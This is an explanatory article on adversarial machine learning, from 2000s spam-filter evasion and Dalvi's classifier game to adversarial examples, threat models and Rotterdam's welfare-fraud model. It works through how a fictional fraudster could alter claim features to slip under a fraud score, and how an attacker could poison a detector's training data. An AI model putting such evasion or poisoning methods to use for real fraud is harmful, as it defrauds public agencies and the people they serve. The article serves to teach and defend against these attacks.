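# Adversarial machine learning, from spam filters to public fraud detection

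## What the field studies and where it came from

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of ways to build systems that withstand them. Attackers include a spammer who rewords a message until it gets past a filter, someone who slips false records into the data a bank's fraud model learns from, and someone who sends a model thousands of queries to copy it. The field grew out of work on spam filters in the early 2000s, and spam is still the easiest example for understanding its basic ideas.

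*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the field as the study of attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML [machine learning] systems" and the design of systems that can withstand them. This is the reference definition, and it covers the whole life of a model: tampering with its training data, feeding it misleading inputs once it is in use, and extracting information it should not reveal. It excludes failures that arise without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

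### Classifiers, scores and errors

Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign a new case to a class such as "suspicious" or "normal". A label is the right answer attached to a past case. A feature is one measured property of a case that the classifier uses as input. Training sets the numbers inside the model so that its outputs match the labels as well as possible.

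*Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes how a Bayesian spam filter scores messages. The user supplies samples of spam and of legitimate mail, called "ham". The filter estimates how strongly each word indicates spam, then combines the estimates for the words in a new message into a score between 0 and 1. It turns the score into a decision using a threshold, a value at which the answer changes. Some filters have two thresholds. SpamBayes, for example, marks messages that score between spam and ham as "unsure" (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011, *Adversarial Machine Learning*).

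A fraud classifier has the same parts. Take a fictional benefit agency whose model looks at four features of each claim and adds them up into a fraud score:

fraud score = 2.0 × *b* + 0.8 × *a* + 1.5 × *s* − 2.5 × *w*

Here *b* is 1 if the claimant's bank account changed in the last 30 days and 0 if not; *a* is the number of other open claims at the same address; *s* is the claimed share of the maximum benefit, from 0 to 1; and *w* is 1 if a wage record confirms employment and 0 if not. The agency flags a claim for review when the score reaches 2.0. Suppose the four weights were learned from past claims that investigators had labelled fraudulent or honest. Two new claims come in.

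| Feature | Fraudulent claim | Points | Honest claim | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account changed | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Other claims at the address | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Share of maximum benefit | 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Wage record | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 |
| **Fraud score** | | **4.95** | | **1.7** |

The agency correctly flags the fraudulent claim and passes the honest one. But the honest claim passes by only 0.3 points, and its score is low mostly because of the wage record. If the employer had filed late, the same claim would have scored 4.2, and the agency would have flagged it. That would be a false positive, an innocent case that the classifier labels suspicious. The opposite error is a false negative. For example, a fraudster with an unchanged bank account, one other claim at the address, no wage record and a claim for 70% of the maximum would score 1.85 and pass.

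Every useful classifier makes both errors at some rate. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham cites a learned spam filter from 1998 that caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. It let through 8 spams in every 100 and blocked about 12 legitimate messages in every 1,000. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. If the agency flagged only claims scoring 5.0 or higher, it would bother fewer honest people but miss the fraudulent claim in the table.

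The rates describe how the filter did on mail that nobody had written with that filter in mind, so none of this involves an attacker yet.

### One filter against another

Spammers started writing messages to get past the filters. The obvious trick was to pad a message with innocent words. In December 2002 Paul Graham, who had done much to popularise Bayesian filters, argued that this would not help them much. To outweigh the incriminating words, a spammer would need words typical of the recipient's own mail, such as the names of friends or terms from work. Those differ from person to person, and the spammer has no way of knowing them.

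Others in the business disagreed. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the learned filter POPFile, noticed that firms selling Bayesian filters tended to consider the trick harmless, while firms selling something else tended to consider it dangerous. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes the two attacks he tried on POPFile and presented at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004.

Graham-Cumming's first attack added random words to a short spam, but POPFile let through only 0.04% of the altered messages. In his second attack, each message carried a "web bug", a remote image that reports back to the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it, so the attacker learned which messages had arrived. He used those results to train a second Bayesian filter on the added words. After 10,000 messages to a single user, the second filter had identified a small set of words that would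 get a spam past POPFile.

In this demonstration, one man attacked his own filter and inbox, and he himself called the method impractical. The attack is also easy to prevent, since a mail program that does not load remote images sends no feedback. Atwood, a programmer, was glad to note in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, his blog post about the talk, that Microsoft had just made Outlook Express block such images from unknown senders. Still, the demonstration seriously weakens Graham's argument, because the spammer could learn the recipient's private vocabulary from the filter's own decisions.

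A member of a Python mailing list suggested a shortcut, which was to take words from the recipient's public web pages and postings. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tested this too. It worked less well than the feedback method, but his filter treated around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address online as "pure ham". He attributed the weakness to the filters being naive, in that an innocent word counts in a message's favour wherever it appears.

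Graham-Cumming and his contemporaries called all such tricks "poisoning". The word now means only tampering with the data or process from which a model learns. Adding words to a message does not change the target filter, so it is now called evasion, which means altering an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it.

### Classification as a game

The theory followed in August of the same year. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that nearly all data mining implicitly assumes that whatever produces the data does not react to the person analysing it, an assumption that spammers violate. Methods that allow the data to drift over time are not enough, because spammers change their messages in response to the filter, so the drift depends on the classifier itself.

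"Adversarial Classification" models classification as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier's payoff rises with each correct decision and falls with each error, and measuring a feature may also reduce it. Adversary's payoff rises when a malicious case passes as innocent and falls with every feature he changes. He can alter only his own malicious cases. The penalty for changes keeps the game realistic, since a spammer gains nothing by getting a message past the filter if his edits stop it from selling anything.

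The classifier in the paper is naive Bayes, then the standard choice for spam. For each feature, it divides the probability of that feature's value in spam by its probability in legitimate mail, takes the logarithm, and adds up the results. The fictional agency's fraud score has the same form, in that each feature contributes some points and the total is compared with a threshold. The threshold follows from the values assigned to Classifier's right and wrong decisions. In the experiments, a correct decision was worth 1, a missed spam −1, and a blocked legitimate message −10, −100 or −1,000. At −10, blocking is the better choice only if the message is more than (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. At −1,000, it must be about 500 times as likely.

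Adversary's problem is then a piece of shopping. The gap is the distance by which his message exceeds the threshold, and each possible change has a price and takes a certain amount off the score. He looks for

the cheapest set of changes whose total reduction in the score ≥ gap

and he carries them out only if their total price is less than what he gains by getting through. For the fraudulent claim in the table above, the gap is 4.95 − 2.0 = 2.95 points (since the agency flags at exactly 2.0, he would need a shade more). Whether a fraudster can close it depends on what each change would cost him in the real world.

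Classifier replies by working backwards. Given a message *x′*, she asks how often spam would look like this once Adversary had done his best:

P(*x′* | spam, after changes) = the sum of P(*x* | spam) over every original *x* that Adversary would send as *x′*

Classifier blocks an innocent-looking message if it is exactly what several common spam messages would become after the disguise that takes the least effort.

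The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. Getting a spam through was worth 20 to Adversary. Under one set of rules he could add words at a price of 1 each, hence up to 20 words; under another he could only replace words with synonyms, again at 1 each. With the cost of a blocked legitimate message at 10, Dalvi and colleagues report these errors:

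| Filter and messages | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate mail blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard filter, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Standard filter, words added | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, words added | 93 | 0 |
| Standard filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The second row shows that a filter that had caught four in five spam messages caught none after an attacker added at most 20 words to each. This failure could not be seen in the filter's results on legitimate mail.

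The recovery in the third row deserves more caution. Both players know each other's costs exactly, and Adversary knows the filter's internal numbers. Adversary also believes the filter is an ordinary one, and Classifier correctly assumes that Adversary will make the best move against such a filter. Nobody has tampered with the training data. The defender can therefore predict the attack, so 93 missed spams is closer to a best case than to a forecast. Dalvi and colleagues concede that full knowledge of the other side's costs is unlikely in practice, though they think a rough guess is often possible.

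They also ran the game for many rounds, with adding words as Adversary's only tactic. The adversary-aware filter stayed well ahead of the plain one, but at the highest penalty its performance kept swinging between two values. Adversary filled his spam with words that had looked innocent in the previous round, which made those words suspicious. He then dropped them until they looked innocent again, and went back to using them.

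The paper mentions fraud in its abstract, in its introduction as a field where "perpetrators learn to avoid the actions that previously gave them away", and in its list of future work, but its experiments don't cover it. It therefore supports the claim that fraud models fail under attack only by analogy with spam filtering. The analogy is imperfect because reading the words in an email costs almost nothing, whereas an agency may have to pay staff to verify an address, so the experiments didn't test the part of the theory that deals with the cost of measuring features. Fourteen years later, *Adversarial classification* (2018), which takes up the same game, also used fraud as a hypothetical example, opening with fraudsters who learn to adjust the size and number of their transactions.

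### What computer security added

Soon after the game appeared, Lowd and Meek objected in *Adversarial Learning* that it was unrealistic to assume an attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier. They asked how he might learn enough about it to attack, and gave efficient ways to do this for simple classifiers that add up weighted features. Their objection is typical of computer security, where people had long assumed an intelligent opponent and argued about what exactly he could do. Huang and colleagues compare the situation to chess, where a player must foresee the opponent's reply as well as have a good plan.

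Unless defenders plan ahead, they end up in an arms race in which each defence addresses only the last attack. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) gives the example of image spam. Around 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images to get past filters that analysed only text. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then blurred the images with noise. Biggio and Roli recommend that, before putting a system into use, defenders write a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, then build the attacks that follow from it and run them against the system.

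Such a test is only as informative as the attack it uses. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack got 0.025% of the malicious files past it. They supposed that the detector was robust because it was nonlinear, meaning that it did more than add up weighted features. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. They and their colleagues developed an attack that follows the gradient, the direction in feature space in which the classifier's score falls fastest. It defeated nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used this method and found that PDF detectors of this kind were vulnerable.

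In December of that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported much the same thing in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. While studying what image-recognition networks learn, they found that a change a person can hardly see could make a network misclassify a picture. An input altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it is now called an adversarial example. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness mainly to the networks' linear nature, a trait they share with the spam filters of 2004.

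These results made the subject famous, and many later papers date the field from them. Biggio and Roli call that a misconception and date the field to 2004, with the work of Dalvi and colleagues. They have a personal interest in the question, since their own attack on neural networks came out before the better-known one, but the spam papers support their date. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits the first observation of such small, misleading changes to Szegedy and colleagues alone.

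## How an attack differs from an ordinary model error

In the 2004 experiment, the standard filter missed 94 spams before anyone attacked it. These were ordinary model errors, meaning wrong outputs that nobody caused on purpose. After the spammer added words, the filter missed 387 more because of an attack, which is a deliberate act that makes a model err, degrades it, or extracts information it should not reveal.

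Every fraudulent claim is deliberate, but it is an attack on the model only when the fraudster shapes or picks the claim so that the model will pass it. A fraudster may never think about how the agency checks claims. If his claim happens to pass, the agency has suffered a fraud and its model has made an ordinary error. Vassilev and colleagues similarly define a violation of a model's integrity as "deliberate interference" that forces the system to produce the predictions the attacker wants.

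### Average-case and worst-case risk

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set the usual measure of a model's errors beside one that allows for an attacker. The usual measure is

average-case risk = E[ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) ]

and the other is

worst-case risk = E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

In both formulas, *x* is a case (for the fictional agency, the four feature values of a claim) and *y* is the right answer, "fraudulent" or "honest". Cases come from *D*, the data distribution, which determines how often each combination of *x* and *y* occurs. *θ* stands for the numbers the model learns in training, such as the four weights in the fraud score. *L* is the loss, a penalty for a bad answer. In its simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. E means the average over cases drawn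 from *D*. With this simple loss, average-case risk is the error rate.

In the second formula, *δ* is a change to the case, *S* is the set of changes open to the attacker, and "max" selects the change that does the most damage. Mądry and colleagues work with images and choose *S* so that the altered image still looks like the original to a person. A benefit agency would need a different *S*. An honest claimant has no reason to fool the model, so for honest claims *S* contains only "no change". For a fraudulent claim, it contains every change the fraudster could make in practice and still profit. "No change" always belongs to *S*, so worst-case risk is never lower than average-case risk.

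The fraudulent claim from the earlier table shows how much the average-case and worst-case risks can differ. Its features were (1, 2, 0.9, 0) for bank account, other claims at the address, share of the maximum, and wage record. It scored 4.95 and the agency flagged it, so it adds nothing to the average-case risk. But suppose the fraudster could have kept his old bank account and filed from an address with no other claims. The features would then be (0, 0, 0.9, 0), and the claim would score 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 and pass, so it counts as a full error in the worst-case risk.

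Even the second formula understates the defender's risk, because it still starts from cases drawn at random from *D*. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that real attackers often choose their own starting point. They can also reuse it.

Suppose the agency's model catches 95% of the fraudulent claims in its test set, which is made up of past claims set aside to evaluate it. If 1,000 unrelated fraudulent claims arrive, the model will miss about 50, and in 19 batches out of 20 it will miss between about 36 and 64. But if someone finds one type of claim that the model misses and files it 1,000 times, the model may miss all 1,000.

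| Claims that copy the missed type, of 1,000 | Fraudulent claims missed | Caught in live use | Caught in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 145 | 85.5% | 95% |
| 500 | 525 | 47.5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 95% |

The last column stays the same because the test set holds old claims and the model has not changed. Adding recent claims to the test set helps less than one might expect, because a fraudulent claim that passes goes into the records as honest unless somebody finds it by other means.

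Finding a type of fraud that a model misses can take little skill. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes that the model will get his case wrong. If a model misses 5% of fraud, someone filing unrelated fraudulent claims would need 20 attempts on average to get one through. Each failed attempt could prompt an investigation, however, and more efficient search methods exist.

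Goodfellow, who co-wrote that paper, disagrees with the others about what to measure. They suspect that a model is easier to attack if it errs on a larger share of possible inputs. He replies that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find and repeat. He also thinks it is too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. The paper reproduces a comparison of three image classifiers on this basis. One hardened model was a better choice than the undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. An agency could weigh the two risks in the same way, but it would need an estimate of how much of its fraud adapts to the model, which few agencies are likely to have.

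### The same claim, filed three times

The claim (0, 0, 0.9, 0) scores 1.35 no matter who files it. It could come from a fraudster who hides a cash job and knows nothing about the model, but passes by luck because he lives alone and has had the same bank account for years. Another fraudster could file the same claim after working out that changed accounts and shared addresses count against him, and arranging his claim to avoid both. An honest person who lives alone and has lost her job could also file it.

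The agency's model is right about the honest claimant and makes an ordinary error on the lucky fraudster. The calculating fraudster has attacked it. All three claims have the same four numbers, so no formula applied to those numbers could tell them apart. The error and the attack differ in how each fraudster selected the input.

Gilmer and colleagues likewise use "adversarial example" to mean an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. They stress that the input's source matters and that the input itself need not be special in any way. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a small alteration to a case that the model had handled correctly. Filing an unaltered claim because one knows it will pass is an attack, even though the claim falls outside this narrower meaning.

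When an agency discovers a fraudulent claim that its model passed, investigators cannot tell from the score whether anyone deliberately tried to fool the model. They need other evidence, such as a run of near-identical claims or messages in which people share what works.

### Failures with and without an attacker

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, divide the failures of machine learning systems into eleven intentional kinds and six unintentional ones. Intentional failures are caused by an active adversary who wants a wrong classification, private training data or a copy of the model. Unintentional failures occur when a system produces an outcome that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses the same division and classes ordinary software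 faults, such as coding errors, as unintentional.

Seven of the eleven attacks on the list break no technical rule of access. The attacker sends the model an input, as any user might, and the system processes it normally. For example, a fraudster who designs a claim to pass submits it through the same form as everyone else. The other four attacks involve a dishonest supplier, tampering with a model on its way to the user, a backdoor, or an ordinary security flaw in the surrounding software. An agency therefore cannot rely on looking for break-ins to recognise attacks.

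The unintentional list fits ordinary model error less well. When a fraud model misses 5% of fraud, its mistakes are neither formally correct nor, as a rule, completely unsafe. They fall outside the field as Vassilev and colleagues define it. The list also includes "natural adversarial examples", unaltered inputs that somebody found by searching for cases the model gets wrong. Whether they belong there depends on who searched for them. If the agency's own staff find such a claim, it is an ordinary error, but a fraudster who finds and files it has carried out an attack.

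Siva Kumar and colleagues drew up the lists for practical use. Microsoft used them to change how it develops software, so that all its engineers who build learned systems write a threat model before release. The lists also give its incident responders a standard way to classify reported weaknesses. Someone has to decide whether a failure goes to the security team or to the people who maintain the model.

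Drift can look very much like an attack. It occurs when a model's inputs change over time so that patterns from the training data no longer hold. Siva Kumar and colleagues give the example of two game-playing programs that learned to avoid lava in a simulation but failed to avoid it when researchers moved it slightly.

In the fictional agency, drift might begin with a bank merger. An honest claimant with no other claims at her address, no wage record and a claim for 40% of the maximum scores 0.6. When the merger gives her a new account number, her score rises to 2.6, and the agency flags her and thousands of the bank's other customers without anyone having intended it.

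A useful test is whether the cases would have changed in the same way with a different model. The merger would have gone ahead whatever the model's weights were, so the agency can collect new claims, retrain the model and expect the repair to last until something else changes. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender can do the same against an attacker whose method ignores the model, since that method also produces a fixed stream of cases to learn from. An attacker who studies the model will study the retrained one too, so the repair may not last.

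### Rotterdam

A model can do serious harm without an attacker. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain how they analyzed this model for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published the results with the magazine WIRED in 2023.

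The model combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people by a few yes-or-no questions, with later trees correcting the mistakes of earlier ones. It had learned from people the city had already investigated and labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". It used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' remarks on people's appearance, to give each person a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked everyone by score and investigated about 1,000 of those at the top each year. Some investigations were only document checks, while others involved home visits where officers reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and in some cases the end of all payments.

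By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. If random checks would find fraud in 10 of 100 people, say, the model would find it in 15 and send investigators to 85 who had done nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city investigated repeatedly although she had done nothing wrong.

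The model was also biased, in that it scored some groups as more suspicious than others. To measure this, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training data that differed only in gender, with everyone listed as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They ran tests of this kind on all 315 inputs. Women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch were among those who got higher scores. The tests cannot show how often the model was wrong about each group, because the city did not release data on which groups had committed fraud. The training data also did not represent the city's welfare recipients as a whole.

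Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its internal assessments had found bias it could not remove. According to WIRED, outside auditors had also found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them.

None of this was an attack, because city staff chose the inputs to catch fraud. If an employee had added false "yes fraud" labels to one group's records to skew the model, that would have been poisoning, even though the outcome might have looked the same. Testing the model against fraudsters who adapt to it would have revealed little or nothing of what was wrong in Rotterdam, because such a test finds guilty people whom the model misses, and the worst damage there was to innocent people whom it flagged.

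The city also leaked private data without being attacked. It refused to give the journalists its training data but sent them charts summarising each variable, and the files behind those charts contained real records without names. Attackers can sometimes recover training data by sending a model carefully chosen queries, but here the reporters only had to look at a web page's source code.

### Do errors and attacks share a cause?

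Two papers from 2019 seem to weaken the distinction between ordinary errors and attacks, since both trace adversarial examples to quite normal properties of the model.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared the errors an attacker finds with those that random noise produces. They took a correctly classified image, added random noise to every pixel value, and asked how often the model got the noisy copies wrong. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features, this rate determines exactly how far the nearest error is from the original image:

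*d* = −*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

Here *d* is the distance to the nearest misclassified image, *σ* is the strength of the noise on each pixel value, and *μ* is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. Φ⁻¹(*μ*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *μ* of the area to its left, which is −2.33 for 1%. If the noise has strength 0.1 and the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the nearest misclassified image is about 0.23 away.

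Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The noise changes every number a little, which moves a typical noisy copy 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away from the original. Yet the model makes an error on an image more than 20 times closer to the original. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, most of which hardly affect the model's answer, while an attacker puts the whole change into the one direction that leads to the error.

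Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured several of them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error they could find. Most of the distances were close to those given by the linear formula. They concluded that adversarial examples this close need no special theory, because they follow from how often the networks fail under noise.

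How much of this applies to fraud models depends on the number of features. For a linear model with four features of similar scale, a typical noisy copy lies 2*σ* from the original and the nearest error 2.33*σ*, so the attacker gains nothing by searching for the nearest error. With 315 features, the number in Rotterdam's model, a typical noisy copy lies nearly 18*σ* away and the nearest error is more than seven times closer. This comparison is only rough, because Rotterdam's model was not linear, many of its inputs were categories, and a fraudster cannot change his age by a tenth of a year.

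Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues explain adversarial examples differently in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They call a feature useful if it correlates with the right answer on average, and non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training rewards a model for using any feature that helps predict the answer, so the model learns non-robust features as well as robust ones. In image recognition, the non-robust ones can be patterns that people do not notice.

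In one experiment, researchers altered ordinary pictures slightly so that a standard model mistook each one for something else. If the model mistook a dog for a cat, for example, they labelled the picture "cat". To a person, the collection looked mislabelled, but a new model trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about what cats look like to a model.

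In the fraud score, a recent change of bank account is a feature of this kind that anyone can understand. Suppose that 60% of past fraudulent claims came with such a change, against 10% of honest ones. The change is a useful sign, so the agency gives it 2.0 points. Ilyas and colleagues measure usefulness as the average of *y* × *f*, where *y* is +1 for fraud and −1 for honesty, and *f* is the feature, shifted so that its average is zero. With equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, the result is +0.25 (ignoring a rescaling that does not affect its sign). If the fraudsters then all keep their old accounts, it drops to −0.05, and only honest claimants receive the 2.0 points.

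Neither explanation covers every case. Ilyas and colleagues concede in a footnote that Nakkiran had built adversarial examples that use no non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether those features are really useful. Ford and colleagues suggest that a model that makes fewer errors under noise will be harder to attack, whereas Ilyas and colleagues think a model becomes vulnerable partly by learning its data well. An agency that deleted the bank account feature would be safer against fraudsters who adapt, but it would catch fewer of the others.

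Both results are about why a model has weak points. They give good reason to doubt that attacks exploit a separate kind of defect that engineers could remove without also reducing ordinary errors. But an attack is still something a person does, and fraudsters who copy a claim that passes can raise the miss rate from 5% to 100% without any change in the model.

### Four hard cases

Calling something an attack on a model's accuracy requires showing that the model gave a wrong answer and that somebody acted to get it. Both are harder to show when people adapt to a model without lying. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) call this gaming, which they describe as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" to gain an unintended advantage. Their example is a school that considers how many books applicants have at home, because the number correlates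 with success in class. Parents who learn this can buy an attic full of books that nobody will read.

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who has seen it, may change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he changes his features to turn a rejection into an acceptance only if the change costs less than 2. Jury does well when her decision matches the right answer for Contestant's original features.

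Suppose that children do well if their home has more than 100 books, and that each extra book costs 0.04. If Jury admits every child whose home has at least 101 books, any family with at least 52 will find it worthwhile to buy the rest. If she requires 150, a family with 101 will still buy the other 49 for 1.96, but a family with 100 won't, because it would have to pay 2.00. Jury now admits exactly the right children, but every family with 101 to 149 books has to buy some it does not need.

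The calculation is easy because the cost function is simple. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cost functions of this type. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, no method can find even a good approximation in reasonable time for cost functions in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding classifiers that only have to outperform similar ones.

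The family that buys more books to raise its count from 60 has made the classifier wrong on purpose. This is an attack by the definition used here, even though the family has not lied or broken any rule. The term describes what someone did to the model and does not by itself determine whether that person deserves blame.

A taxpayer who stays under a published limit is usually doing something more innocent than this. Suppose a tax authority announces extra checks on deductions above 5,000, and he claims 4,900. If he spent 4,900, or spent 6,000 and gave up part of his deduction to avoid the paperwork, his return is correct and a model that passes it makes no error. If he spent 1,000 and wrote 4,900 because of the limit, he has committed fraud and evaded the model. In the simple version of the game, nobody checks Contestant's features afterwards, but a tax authority can ask for receipts. *Strategic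 Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes audit risk as the element this theory lacks.

The honest claimant who takes advice on wording is an easier case, and she should not be called an attacker. Say she has an unchanged bank account, no wage record and a claim for 40% of the maximum, and lives in a block of flats where two neighbours also have open claims. She gives only the street number on the form, so the agency counts the neighbours' claims as sharing her address. She scores 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 and is flagged. An adviser tells her to add her flat number, her score falls to 0.6 and the claim passes. She changed her input deliberately, with the model's answer in mind, but the change turned a wrong answer into a right one. For much the same reason, Hardt and colleagues reject the older games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, since a school and a good student both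 gain when the school admits her.

If the adviser gives hundreds of clients the same sentence to copy, though, their claims will resemble the near-identical claims of an organised fraud. A fraudster who follows the same advice and invents a flat number has attacked the model. The agency would have to check the address to tell the fraudster from an honest client.

A loophole that someone finds by accident and then shares starts as an ordinary error and becomes an attack. The first false claim to pass is one of the 50 ordinary misses in 1,000. Once its author has told others, and they file the same type of claim because it passes, each copy is part of an attack, although neither the model nor the claim has changed. Gilmer and colleagues collected a harmless example from Twitter, where users of an app that recognises hot dogs posted pictures of other things it had mistaken for one. As far as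 anyone could tell, these users had no expertise in machine learning. A loophole in the law is different, because if the rules entitle people to the money, the model is right to pass their claims.

The identity thief is the hardest of the four to classify. He files a claim in another person's name, and every detail on it is true of that person. The claim is fraudulent because that person did not file it, so a model that passes it has made a mistake. But the thief may not have been thinking about a model. He needed a name that would bring in money and used the one he had. Gilmer and colleagues warn that if an attacker can reach his goal more easily without causing a labelling error, the study of adversarial examples may be missing the real problem. They mention forged cheques, which worked long before machines read cheques. By that reasoning, the thief has attacked the agency but not the model,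 and the model's mistake is an ordinary error. If he has a thousand stolen identities and picks those that will get the lowest fraud scores, he has also attacked the model, even though every detail he submits is still true of the person named.

Retraining the four-feature model would not help against either version, because the thief's claim has the same feature values as the one his victim would have filed. Agencies have faced identity fraud on a large scale. To catch it, they have to find out who is actually filing, and none of the four features measures that.

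## Threat models: what the attacker wants, knows and can change

Whether a model is secure depends on what the attacker can do. A thief who files under a stolen name can get past the fictional agency's model without changing any of its four features, but most fraudsters have to change some. If the claimant whose fraudulent claim scored 4.95 can go back to his old bank account but can't find another address, the claim still scores 2.95 and the agency flags it. If he can do both, it scores 1.35 and passes, with the same weights and threshold.

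The 2004 spam filter missed more spam when the spammer could add words than when he could only swap synonyms. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers* (2017) treats a classifier's security as the drop in performance it could suffer under potential attacks, so a classifier has a separate security figure for each attack considered.

A threat model determines which attacks to consider. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) argues that defenders also need security goals, which state what the system has to protect. The agency might aim to avoid paying false claims and to keep paying honest ones on time.

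Vassilev and colleagues note that cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under certain assumptions, while widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. People mostly adopt defences for learning algorithms because those defences seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

### Three axes from 2006

The usual vocabulary for sorting attacks goes back to a group at Berkeley. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used the example of an intrusion detection system, which is software that labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. They described attacks on it along three axes.

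- Influence is about training. A causative attack changes what the model learns by way of its training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works by probing the model or analysing it offline.
- Security violation is about the damage. An integrity attack gets intrusions accepted as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
- Specificity runs from targeted attacks, which concern one case or a few, to indiscriminate ones, where any error of the right kind will do.

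Combining the two ends of each axis gives eight classes of attack. The spammer of 2004, who added words to get any of his messages through, made an exploratory, indiscriminate integrity attack. An investigator who mislabels past cases so that the agency's next model will approve his cousin's claim makes a causative, targeted integrity attack.

It is harder to see why anyone would attack a benefit agency's availability. One motive that Barreno and colleagues suggest is a merchant's wish to block a competitor's sales traffic, which has no close parallel among claimants. But Barreno and colleagues also point out that an attacker may cause errors to make the administrators switch the system off. A fraud ring that got thousands of honest people flagged might get the model shut down, and could then file false claims without the model screening them. The second axis therefore describes the immediate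 damage, which may differ from the attacker's ultimate goal.

The 2006 paper also has a small calculation that shows why it is useful to state a threat model fully. A detector accepts all traffic that falls within a fixed radius of the average of past traffic. It periodically recalculates the average to include the new traffic it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept one particular intrusion that lies outside this radius. He knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new traffic, but the average already includes *N* honest points when he starts.

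His best move is to place each new point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of his target. When the average rests on *n* points, a new point one radius away pulls it 1/(*n* + 1) of a radius towards the target. After *M* new points, the total shift in radii is

1/(*N* + 1) + 1/(*N* + 2) + … + 1/(*N* + *M*) ≤ ln(1 + *M*/*N*)

so to move the sphere by *D* radii he needs

*M* ≥ *N* × (e^*D* − 1)

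If there are 1,000 honest points, the attacker must add at least 1,719 to shift the sphere by one radius and 6,390 to shift it by two. If he can add only 100, he cannot shift it by a tenth of a radius, so the detector is secure against him unless his target lies very close to the sphere's edge. Barreno and colleagues chose this detector because they could analyse it exactly, and don't present it as the state of the art. Few real models can be analysed so exactly, but it makes sense to ask of any model how much an attacker of a stated kind would have to do.

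### Goals and capabilities in the NIST scheme

NIST's 2025 guidance keeps integrity and availability as attacker goals and adds privacy. For predictive models, which include classifiers, an availability attack denies other users "timely and reliable access" to the system. A privacy attack extracts restricted information about the people in the training data or about the model itself, so copying the agency's four weights counts as a privacy attack even though it reveals nothing about any claimant.

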